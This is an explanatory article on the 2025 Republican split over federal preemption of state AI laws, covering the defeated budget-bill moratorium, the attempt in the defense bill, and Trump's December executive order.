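# The MAGA populist opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025

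## What preemption means and which Republicans opposed it

In 2025 the United States had no general federal law on artificial intelligence, and most of the rules written specifically for AI came from the states. The Trump administration, Republican leaders in Congress and much of the AI industry tried three times that year to stop the states from regulating AI, first through a budget bill, then through a defense bill, and in December through an executive order. They wanted preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Democrats mostly opposed it, and so did a good part of Donald Trump's own Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement. The movement's best-known broadcasters and activists called it an "AI amnesty" for the big technology companies.

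### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even where state law conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, divides the doctrine into two kinds. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. In implied preemption, courts infer the intent to displace state law from the federal law's structure and purpose. They may find that federal rules already occupy the whole field, as with nuclear safety, that nobody could comply with both federal and state law, or that the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In every case, courts ask what Congress intended. They sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare, but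 the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently.

Preemption is common in federal law on banking, air travel, medicines and car safety. Supporters usually cite the value of uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies, as Adkins and colleagues report, while opponents cite states' freedom to experiment and voters' greater control over state governments.

A president has far less power than Congress to preempt state law. Charlie Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that an executive order announces policy and instructs federal officials, but it is not a statute and generally cannot displace a state's statutes. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but they need authority from Congress. Congress had not given the president that authority over state AI rules, according to the Brennan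 Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025). A few days before Trump signed his order, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote on X that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", though Congress "could, theoretically" (Michigan Public, 2025).

During 2025 politicians used the word preemption, or some softer phrase, for three quite different policies.

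One form of preemption is a federal standard, in which Congress writes rules for AI that override state rules on the same subject. Companies then follow one set of rules instead of what supporters call a "patchwork" of fifty. Even some critics of the 2025 proposals could accept this. Michael Lind, a columnist at UnHerd (2025), thought a single national standard might make sense if it addressed the concerns that had led state lawmakers to act. Bullock warns, however, that because federal AI policy is much more popular than a ban on state policy, advocates of preemption had started saying "federal framework" when their main aim was to remove state laws.

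A moratorium removes state rules and puts nothing in their place. The version that the House of Representatives passed in its budget bill, Section 43201(c), provided that no state or locality "may enforce any law or regulation" regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, quotes the text and objects that it would have barred state rules whether or not they conflicted with federal ones. States could still have passed new laws, as Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* points out, but they had little reason to pass laws they could not enforce. Supporters described a narrower measure. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* presents it as reaching only laws that specifically target AI. The House text did exempt laws that apply to everyone,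 measures that help AI development, and provisions that create criminal liability, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards.

A funding condition leaves state laws in force but withholds federal money from states that enforce them. On June 5, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee released a text that would have required states to observe the ten-year moratorium in order to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet service. Bullock cites an observation by Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry that small, rural, conservative states need the broadband money, whereas California and New York can afford to refuse it. The condition, which Republicans intended to rein in California, would therefore have put the most pressure on Republican-run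 states. The administration kept the idea after the budget fight. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of each state's "AI regulatory climate" in connection with federal funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025).

### The state laws at stake

The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) cites a Stanford count of 131 AI laws enacted by 43 states since 2016. California had 20 AI laws at risk and 30 more proposals before its legislature. But many Republican-run states also had AI laws and did not want to lose them, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025).

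The best known of these laws is Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, which Governor Bill Lee, a Republican, signed in March 2024. State law already protected a person's name, image and likeness from unauthorized use. The act added the voice, so a singer can sue someone who clones it with AI. Republican majority leaders in both chambers backed it, as did the music business, which supports more than 61,000 jobs in the state, according to the Tennessee Governor's Office's *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law* (2024). The moratorium was less certain to preempt the act than the act's defenders implied. Cantwell, who opposed the moratorium, listed laws of this type as only "possibly" preempted. The act covers a voice whether the recording is real or simulated, so it looks rather like a law of general application.

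Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, requires certain businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with generative AI, and others to say so when a consumer asks. It also created a state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office made mental health chatbots an early priority, and its work helped shape a second law, HB 452, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. HB 452, enacted in March 2025, requires suppliers of these chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, bars them from sharing user data without authorization, and limits advertising. The state can enforce the law with fines, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

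Arkansas passed three AI laws in 2025. Act 927 deals with intellectual property in AI output, Act 159 protects people from the use of their likeness in AI without consent, and Act 977 extends the state's law on child sexual abuse material to images made with AI. The Arkansas Governor's Office's *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed* credits the moratorium's defeat with letting all three take effect. For Act 977, this depends on the draft of the moratorium. The House text excepted criminal provisions, so it would probably have left the act in force, but the Senate committee's June text dropped the exception, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out.

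Supporters of preemption brought up Colorado more than any of these. Its 2024 AI Act, which Democratic governor Jared Polis signed with stated reservations, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It also required users of the systems to run risk-management programs. Trump's December order criticized the law by name. The law never took effect, because Colorado's legislature delayed it and then replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter one, SB 26-189. The replacement drops the duty of care and the impact assessments and starts on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026). CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported that the new law still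 requires notice to people when AI plays a part in consequential decisions about them.

Preemption also put lesser-known provisions at risk. Cantwell counted 17 states, including Texas, Tennessee, Montana and Nebraska, whose privacy laws let residents opt out of automated profiling. Montana also lets a candidate sue over a deceptive deepfake that appears shortly before an election.

### The Republicans who objected

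Steve Bannon, an adviser to Trump in his first term, hosts *War Room*, a podcast with a large following in the movement. He wants to stop the race to build machines smarter than people, and he argues for this in religious as well as political terms. Much of his material comes from Joe Allen, who works on the podcast and wrote *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, which has a foreword by Bannon. Allen told the journalist Nicky Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that he regards building such a machine as blasphemous.

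Mike Davis is a lawyer who founded the Article III Project, a conservative legal advocacy group. He clerked for Justice Neil Gorsuch and was Senator Chuck Grassley's chief counsel for nominations. He also leads the Internet Accountability Project, which campaigns to rein in the large technology companies, according to LittleSis, a database of political connections. He had political contacts and opposed these companies before anyone proposed a moratorium on state AI laws.

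The leading populist voices in Congress were Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. Greene voted for the House budget bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, and later said she would have voted no if she had known. An official at Americans for Responsible Innovation told Woolf that Hawley was among the first lawmakers to want the proposal dead. Hawley attributed the proposal's persistence to money.

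"Populist right" is a fair name for these people if it means the nationalist and anti-corporate wing of Trump's movement. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) calls Bannon and Davis "influential populists", and Woolf puts Bannon and Greene in the same camp. It is hard to tell from the label which arguments they would use. Greene's first complaint was that the moratorium violated states' rights. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill, she cited both federalism and human safety, writing that "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now".

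The label fits the governors badly. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had been Trump's White House press secretary, and in her newspaper article against the moratorium, *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*, she called herself a "conservative governor and strong supporter of the president". On June 27, 2025, she and 16 other Republican governors wrote to the leaders of both chambers. They endorsed the budget bill and "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance", but asked Congress to remove a provision that stripped states of the power to protect their citizens. The letter was not hostile to the AI industry as such. The signers included Bill Lee of Tennessee and Spencer Cox of Utah, whose states had AI laws to defend. In remarks to The Daily Signal, Sanders also claimed common ground with the House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of hard-line conservatives.

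Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was closer to the governors than to Bannon. She wanted to protect her state's music industry and had a long interest in children's safety online, but she did not oppose preemption in principle. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, she held that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a preemptive federal law. A federal standard she considered strong enough would therefore resolve her objection.

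DeSantis, who did not sign the governors' letter, is harder to place because he combined populist language with an ordinary conservative legal argument. WUSF (2025) reported him saying that a ten-year preemption amounts to letting a "handful of tech companies" drive the train while everyone else rides along. According to Orlando Weekly, he also told reporters that Florida would be legislating within its rights under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. He was in his last term, which may have made it politically easier to defy Trump. In January 2026, he used his final state-of-the-state address to press for AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on 'Real Perils' of AI, Data Centers* (2026).

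Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, a libertarian who usually wants less regulation from any level of government, also resisted the moratorium. His opposition suggests that not everyone in this coalition wanted strict rules for AI. Some wanted only to keep Washington from deciding the matter for the states.

### The supporters, and an older quarrel

The tech right, the investors, executives and officials around Trump who want light regulation of AI, supported the moratorium. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's chief adviser on AI, known as the White House "AI czar". Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's strongest advocate in the Senate, chaired the Commerce Committee, where the broadband condition originated. Davis later said that Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had pressed Trump to back the moratorium, according to *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed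 a Ban*, an Associated Press account published by Broadband Breakfast.

Marc Andreessen, who runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz, provided money. The two describe themselves as "single-issue donors" who will fund candidates of either party who share their view of technology. In August 2025 the firm joined Meta and others in pledging $200 million to two new super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit, to oppose politicians skeptical of AI. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, contributed policy arguments. He had long worked on alternatives to binding regulation, and Hung cites a 2018 article Thierer co-wrote on "soft law", the use of guidance and voluntary standards to govern new technologies.

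The populist right and the tech right were already fighting before Trump's second term began. When he chose Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor, as a White House adviser on AI, the far-right activist Laura Loomer attacked the choice, and the argument soon spread to the H-1B visa, which lets American companies hire skilled workers from abroad. Silicon Valley depends on the visa, but much of Trump's base thinks those jobs should go to Americans, however well they pay. The administration later raised the visa fee to $100,000, but this did not satisfy the critics, Woolf found.

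Elon Musk made the quarrel personal. A technology executive and one of the largest backers of Trump's campaign, he went on to lead the administration's cost-cutting project, the Department of Government Efficiency, which gave him more influence over the government than most of the movement's veterans had. Bannon, a critic of Musk for years, even urged Trump to nationalize Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Salon suggested that the dispute over AI might be part of the same struggle for influence. Rivalry with Musk probably explains some of the opposition, but it cannot explain that of Sanders or Blackburn, or of the governors who had signed AI laws before the moratorium was proposed.

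Trump had reasons to keep both camps on his side. Public Citizen estimated that technology firms had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on him and other Republicans in 2024 and 2025, according to Straight Arrow News' *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns*. The populists spoke to the voters who had made him president. Axios reported that he said nothing specific in public about the moratorium throughout the budget fight.

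## How the moratorium was struck from the 2025 budget bill

### From a think tank to the House bill

Adam Thierer proposed a moratorium in May 2024, in an essay for the R Street Institute. Colorado had just enacted its AI Act, and California's legislature was advancing a bill on the most powerful AI models. Thierer asked Congress for a "learning period" of unspecified length, without heavy regulation of AI. He wanted to block new licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms and any new general-purpose AI regulator, and to preempt state and local rules that interfered with a national market. He based the proposal partly on a 1998 law that limited taxes on internet access. His plan would have restricted federal regulators as well as the states, but it left the states some of their traditional fields, such as education, insurance and law enforcement.

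The industry took up preemption early in 2025, when the administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* found that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all asked for preemption in their submissions. OpenAI and Google also wanted a federal framework, though OpenAI proposed a purely voluntary one. Representative Jay Obernolte, later one of the moratorium's main advocates in the House, told a conference in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

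Ted Cruz floated the idea of a moratorium on state AI laws at a May 8 hearing of his Senate Commerce Committee (*Winning the AI Race*, 2025). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press, 2025). Five days later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium as part of the budget bill.

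Sources quote two versions of this provision, Section 43201(c). The Center for American Progress quotes the committee's version, which referred simply to laws "regulating" AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*, the text that passed the House, covered any state or local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". The House also added the exception for criminal penalties, IAPP reported.

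The moratorium also covered "automated decision systems", a term defined broadly to include any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. That definition went well beyond chatbots and would seem to include programs that rank job applicants or set credit scores.

Read literally, the moratorium's exemptions were narrower than they looked. One clause exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI. Another exempted requirements that a generally applicable law imposed in the same way on comparable software without AI. Because the drafters joined these clauses with "and", an ordinary consumer law that covered AI would have qualified only if it treated comparable software alike and also had promoting AI as its main purpose, and hardly any such law has that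 purpose. Supporters described the measure as if either clause were enough, and a court might have agreed.

The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

### What the Senate changed

The moratorium could not go through the Senate in this form. Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, and the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions from such bills if they do not really concern the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, decides which provisions comply. The House had placed the moratorium in the same section as $500 million for new computer systems at the Commerce Department, but the ban did not depend on the money. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who lobbied against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, told Obsolete he had thought the moratorium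 was far too obviously a policy measure to survive.

Cruz's solution was the broadband condition, tied to a new $500 million for BEAD. Vice President JD Vance and Senator John Cornyn of Texas still expected the parliamentarian to reject the provision. On June 21, to general surprise, she ruled that it complied with the Senate's budget rules.

It was unclear how much money a state risked losing. Lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, found that the condition most likely covered the whole BEAD fund, including money already promised to states. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) discusses this problem and a second one. The moratorium's text said that no state receiving the money "may enforce" its AI laws, and courts had read similar words in the Airline Deregulation Act as allowing companies to sue. An AI company could therefore have sued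 to block a state law, whatever the Commerce Department did about the state's funding. The paper argues that this broke the Byrd Rule, because a third party's right to sue is not a necessary condition of a grant.

On June 26 the parliamentarian reopened her decision, and Republicans revised the text. According to Obsolete, a state would now risk its share of the existing fund only if it took some of the new $500 million. Arnold and Bullock maintained that both problems they had raised were still there on June 30. Even on Obsolete's reading, the offer was strange, because a state that accepted part of the new money would risk its share of a fund about 85 times as large. Obsolete also quantified the pressure the original condition would have put on rural states. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from BEAD, but the money equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent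 of New York's.

The last change was a deal between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, announced on Sunday, June 29. It cut the term to five years and named the kinds of state law that Blackburn wanted to keep: laws on child sexual abuse material, on children's safety online, and on the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. She had another reason to agree. She thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

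These exemptions applied only to general laws that "may address, without undue or disproportionate burden, artificial intelligence" (quoted in Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill*, 2025). That evening, Arnold and Bullock's *The AI Moratorium* (2025), an Institute for Law and AI analysis of the phrase, concluded that the deal would probably not protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the voice-cloning law that Blackburn most wanted to save.

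Arnold and Bullock based their argument partly on the placement of a comma. The draft listed "generally applicable" laws, ending with the common law, and then added the condition about burden after a comma. If the condition applied only to the common law, the ELVIS Act was safe. Arnold and Bullock thought the comma strongly suggested that the condition applied to the whole list. It would also make little sense to apply it to the common law alone, since a body of law that general is unlikely to burden AI in particular. They wrote that the ELVIS Act does burden AI in particular, because it almost exclusively targets AI systems and their output.

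That last point overstates the wording of the act, which is not limited to simulated voices. Tennessee could have argued that its law treated AI like any other means of copying a singer. But the test concerned the burden a law imposed, and most of this law's burden would have fallen on companies that make voice-cloning tools. Arnold and Bullock acknowledged that other readings were possible and expected companies to litigate the question regardless.

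The condition also applied to laws unrelated to singers or children. The previous Senate draft had exempted generally applicable laws regardless of how much they burdened AI. Under the new draft, state laws on facial recognition or data protection might have lost their exemption, so the deal probably widened the moratorium's reach even though it halved its length.

### The opposition before the vote

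Opposition to the moratorium had by then been growing for weeks. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general warned Congress in a letter that it would nullify laws against sexually explicit deepfakes, automated phone scams and algorithms that set discriminatory rents. Obsolete counts 40 signers, while the fullest account of the episode, Tina Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (The Verge, July 2025), counts 37.

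Marjorie Taylor Greene brought the issue to the movement's media on June 3, almost two weeks after the House vote, when she admitted on X that she had overlooked the moratorium in the 940-page bill. If the Senate sent the bill back unchanged, she wrote, "I will not vote for it with this in it." The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so her opposition could in theory defeat it, but some doubted she could carry out the threat. Van Beek expected "unbelievable pressure" on any member who alone blocked Trump's main legislation, and Thierer told Nguyen that many Republicans feared a primary challenge if they opposed the president's priorities.

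Other conservatives had more practical objections. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the moratorium would undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children from harms linked to AI, and that legislators would have no chance to respond for two years. She wrote to both of Texas's U.S. senators asking them to remove the provision. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, also opposed the moratorium, according to the Associated Press. So did a group of parents whose children had died after being harmed online. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

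Senator Josh Hawley promised on Bannon's podcast on June 24 to get the moratorium out of the bill, the Texas Tribune (2025) reported. Two days later, he and Rand Paul reportedly joined Blackburn in a letter asking the majority leader, John Thune, to drop it. The 17 Republican governors sent their own letter on June 27, defending their laws and objecting to the procedure. They wrote that Congress was "burying" the provision in a larger bill "without a thoughtful public debate" and asking the states to wait for "as-yet-unwritten regulations". They accepted that the country was competing with China over AI but refused to trade their citizens' safety for an advantage.

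American Edge, a lobbying group to which Meta has given tens of millions of dollars, told Punchbowl News that it was spending a seven-figure sum on advertisements supporting the moratorium. When Blackburn made her deal with Cruz that weekend, most people following the bill assumed the moratorium would pass.

### June 30 and July 1

According to Nguyen, Mike Davis called Bannon at eight on Monday morning and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon hesitated because he had other parts of the budget bill to promote and a compromise that satisfied Blackburn seemed likely to satisfy his audience. Davis told him that the compromise was "actually worse than the original". This was plausible, because the compromise's burden test might have affected general laws.

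Bannon, Davis and their guests spent hours on air urging viewers to call the Senate. Davis said afterwards that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts with their senators. Spread evenly over the 53 Republicans, that would be only about 170 contacts each. A few wavering offices would have noticed if most of the calls went to them, but Davis gave no breakdown.

The private calls may have mattered more. After Davis went off air, Bannon told Blackburn that his audience would back her and that she need not compromise. Meanwhile, advocacy groups were sending the Institute for Law and AI's analysis to the Senate leadership, according to Transformer. By 2 p.m., a Republican-connected lobbyist had heard that Blackburn would try to remove the provision. At about 6 p.m., Bannon announced on his show that she had abandoned the deal. A Republican aide denied this to reporters, but two hours later Blackburn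 confirmed it, saying in a statement that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". At 9 p.m., she filed an amendment to delete the moratorium, with Democrat Maria Cantwell as cosponsor.

Davis was also lobbying the White House. He told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump directly and advised him to stay neutral despite pressure from the moratorium's backers. They hoped for a public endorsement, which would have given hesitant Republicans political cover, and a rumor spread that it would come at one in the morning. Trump published nothing. He does not seem to have changed his mind about the policy, since Cruz told the Senate that the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" that same night. Any influence Davis had on Trump therefore seems to have been limited to keeping him from endorsing the moratorium publicly.

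The Senate voted during a "vote-a-rama", a session in which senators may offer unlimited amendments to a budget bill. This one lasted 27 hours, according to Inside Privacy. The Senate reached Blackburn's amendment after four in the morning on July 1 and adopted it 99 to 1.

### Why the vote was so lopsided

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats and independents. If all 47 voted to remove the moratorium and Hawley, Paul and Blackburn joined them, the vote would be tied 50 to 50. An amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it, and Vance belonged to an administration that had backed the moratorium, so Blackburn's change of mind was not quite enough. The 51st vote came from Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, who signed on to the amendment late on Monday evening. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) lists her as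 a sponsor alongside Blackburn and Cantwell.

Cruz was still looking for votes at ten o'clock, when he told a reporter that "the night is young". He needed to win back one of the four Republicans or find a Democrat, but Trump had still said nothing, and Cruz had little to offer them. He eventually withdrew the compromise, which left the ten-year version in the bill for senators to keep or delete, and he voted to delete it. Anyone who voted to keep it would have been defending a harsher version that was going to fail, against most Republican governors and without the president's public support.

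Many of the 52 Republican senators who voted to strike the moratorium had been ready to vote for the five-year version a few hours earlier, so their votes are not evidence that all 52 objected to it. Nguyen nonetheless calls the 52 "a blatant demonstration of MAGA political capital". Four Republicans are known to have committed to opposing the moratorium before the compromise collapsed, and two more, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had expressed concerns, according to Obsolete. The Senate never voted on the compromise, so how many others disliked it is unknown. The 99 to 1 margin made it very hard for Thune to restore the moratorium in a final package of amendments passed on party lines, as opponents had worried he would.

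Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment, but this is weak evidence that he supported the moratorium. He opposed the budget bill as a whole and had just announced his retirement after clashing with Trump over it. One explanation at the time was that he was voting against every amendment on principle.

The vote on the bill itself was far closer. Vance broke a tie to pass it in the Senate, 51 to 50. The House agreed to the Senate's version on July 3 by 218 votes to 214, and Trump signed it the next day. With margins this narrow, Republican leaders had good reason not to risk the tax cuts for an AI provision.

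### Who caused the defeat

Republican staff members and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the defeat. The two men agreed, and Bannon compared the defeat to the first battles of the American Revolution. Van Beek, who had no obvious reason to flatter them, also said that events had gone much as they described. Their strongest evidence is that Bannon knew Blackburn's decision two hours before she announced it, which shows that she was talking to him but not that he changed her mind.

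Blackburn's spokesperson, Audrey Cook, denied this part of Nguyen's story after it appeared. Blackburn herself cited "problems with the language" of the deal. IAPP reported that she said on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes while the states had acted.

Her explanation fits Transformer's account, which gives much of the credit to the Institute for Law and AI and to two groups that campaign for AI safeguards, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode. In this account, Blackburn accepted the deal when she believed it protected children and performers, and left it once she learned that it might not. The timing fits, since the analysis came out on Sunday night, advocates circulated it on Monday, and she had withdrawn by Monday evening. But Bannon's call came within the same few hours, and a politician under pressure from a large conservative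 audience has every reason to cite a drafting flaw. She also chose to delete the whole provision when she could have asked Cruz to fix the language.

Cruz blamed "outside interests", listing China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups". His list left out Bannon and the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had spent weeks asking for the moratorium's removal.

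None of these accounts explains why Collins cast the vote that broke the deadlock. She probably doesn't listen to *War Room*, and her reasons are not on record. Hawley and Paul had come out against the moratorium before the June 30 broadcast. Bannon and Davis's most plausible contribution was making it safer for Blackburn to walk away from a deal Trump liked. They may also have helped keep Trump silent while the other Republicans made up their minds. Governors and state legislators had already weakened the provision, and the legal analysis gave Blackburn a specific reason to drop it.

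Transformer concluded that the moratorium would probably have passed if it had covered only state laws aimed at extreme risks, like the California bill that had alarmed Thierer in 2024, because the fight was about children, musicians and the power of technology companies. That is a guess, and a discouraging one for people who worry mainly about catastrophic risk from AI, but Blackburn's conduct supports it, since she had been willing to give up every other kind of state AI law for five years.

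The moratorium's supporters did not treat the vote as final. Within days, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee where the provision had started, said he would look for another way to pass preemption.

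## The defense bill and Trump's executive order

### Preemption in the defense bill

House Republican leaders made the second attempt in November 2025, through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News on November 17 that they were circulating language to revive the ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Negotiators hoped to finish the bill that week, and nobody had published the AI language.

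The Byrd Rule applies only to reconciliation, so the drafters could write a plain ban into the NDAA without tying it to broadband money. But the NDAA in practice needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans had 53. They needed at least seven Democrats, plus one more for every Republican who refused. Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the proposal "a poison pill" on the day Scalise revealed it.

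Trump had kept quiet about the moratorium in public during the summer, but this time he endorsed preemption on the second day, in a Truth Social post on the evening of November 18. He demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", warned that China would otherwise catch up, and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". He also complained that states were forcing "Woke AI" on companies. But according to Quinlan, Scalise's colleagues were circulating a ban on enforcement rather than a federal standard. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, described something milder still, telling reporters the next day that the language should leave states "some role" in how companies operate within their borders, as Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* reported.

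The summer's opponents quickly mobilized again. DeSantis, Sanders and Mike Davis called preemption a bailout for Big Tech, according to Axios. Bannon, Hawley and Greene also opposed it, and Greene again defended the states' right to make their own laws. More than 200 state legislators objected, as did 36 attorneys general, whose letter the National Association of Attorneys General announced in *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*.

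By this point, opponents of preemption also objected to the choice of bill. Congress passes a defense bill every year, and members who vote against it can expect to be accused at the next election of opposing soldiers' pay. Attaching preemption to it would have denied members a separate vote on AI and left them only days to read the text. The governors had made a similar complaint about the budget bill in June. The complaint was stronger in November because the Senate had since rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 in a separate vote. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that there was "really no argument to be made that this has anything to do with defense". Bannon later referred to "jamming AI Amnesty into must-pass legislation", and he probably saw the method as evidence that the policy could not win an open vote.

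Congress often does this, as Quinlan pointed out, and few people object when they like the provision. Trump had also suggested a separate bill as an alternative, but none had broad support, which is why the leaders wanted to use the NDAA.

On December 2, Scalise said the defense bill was not the best place for the measure. The populists' influence on this outcome is difficult to judge. Democrats could probably have blocked the measure alone if they had stayed united, and the Republican dissent mostly raised the number of Democrats Scalise and Thune would have had to win over.

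### The leaked draft and two conservative alternatives

The White House was already preparing to act without Congress. On November 19, the day after Trump's post, the news site Transformer published a draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The six-page draft attacked recent laws in California and Colorado and blamed them on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to Hendrix's *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (2025). It called for a Justice Department task force to sue states. Hendrix cites Transformer's Shakeel Hashim, who observed that this idea resembled a recent Andreessen Horowitz paper on using the Constitution's Commerce Clause against state AI laws. Axios found that the draft gave David Sacks a role in most of the work it assigned to agencies.

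Trump did not sign the draft order. By November 24 the White House had reportedly put it on hold, according to the law firm briefing *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws* (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Morrison Foerster attributes the delay to opposition in Congress, including from Republicans. Waiting also made tactical sense because the defense bill was still under negotiation and Republicans who wanted to protect their states' broadband grants disliked the draft.

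After the attempt to put preemption in the NDAA failed, Trump announced on Monday, December 8, that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order that week. Conservatives then sent the White House two drafts of their own, both with contributions from groups on the right that work on AI and family issues. People involved described the effort to Axios as a "family intervention" (*MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order*).

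One draft would have made "human flourishing" the main objective of national AI policy, defining it as a combination of national security, middle-class prosperity, family health and human well-being. It would also have given the states a part in writing the policy meant to restrain them, through a Federal-State AI Working Group co-chaired by the National Governors Association and the White House science office.

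The other draft still targeted state laws, but only "woke state AI laws", meaning those that allegedly discriminate by race, sex or another protected characteristic. Colorado's act was the obvious candidate. The draft would presumably have spared Tennessee's law on voice cloning and Utah's on mental health chatbots.

Wes Hodges of the Heritage Foundation approved of both and thought it "extreme" to strike down every state AI law because of "a few bad apples". Joe Allen praised the drafts on *War Room* and warned that Republicans would "get wrecked" if they handed the future to men like Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The White House had asked several Republican governors what kind of order Trump could sign, but Axios' sources would not name the governors.

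### What Trump signed on December 11

Trump signed the order on Thursday, December 11, with Cruz, Lutnick and Sacks beside him. He said companies could not be expected to get "50 different approvals from 50 different states" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*). The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), makes it federal policy to sustain American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It does not mention human flourishing or a working group with the states.

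Because an executive order cannot itself override a state's statutes, this one relies on lawsuits, money and agency proceedings.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, but the attorney general may use any other legal ground. Morrison Foerster considered it uncertain how many state laws either argument would defeat without new federal legislation.

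The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. Much of the rest of the order depends on this list, which was supposed to help the task force choose its targets and to determine which states would lose money.

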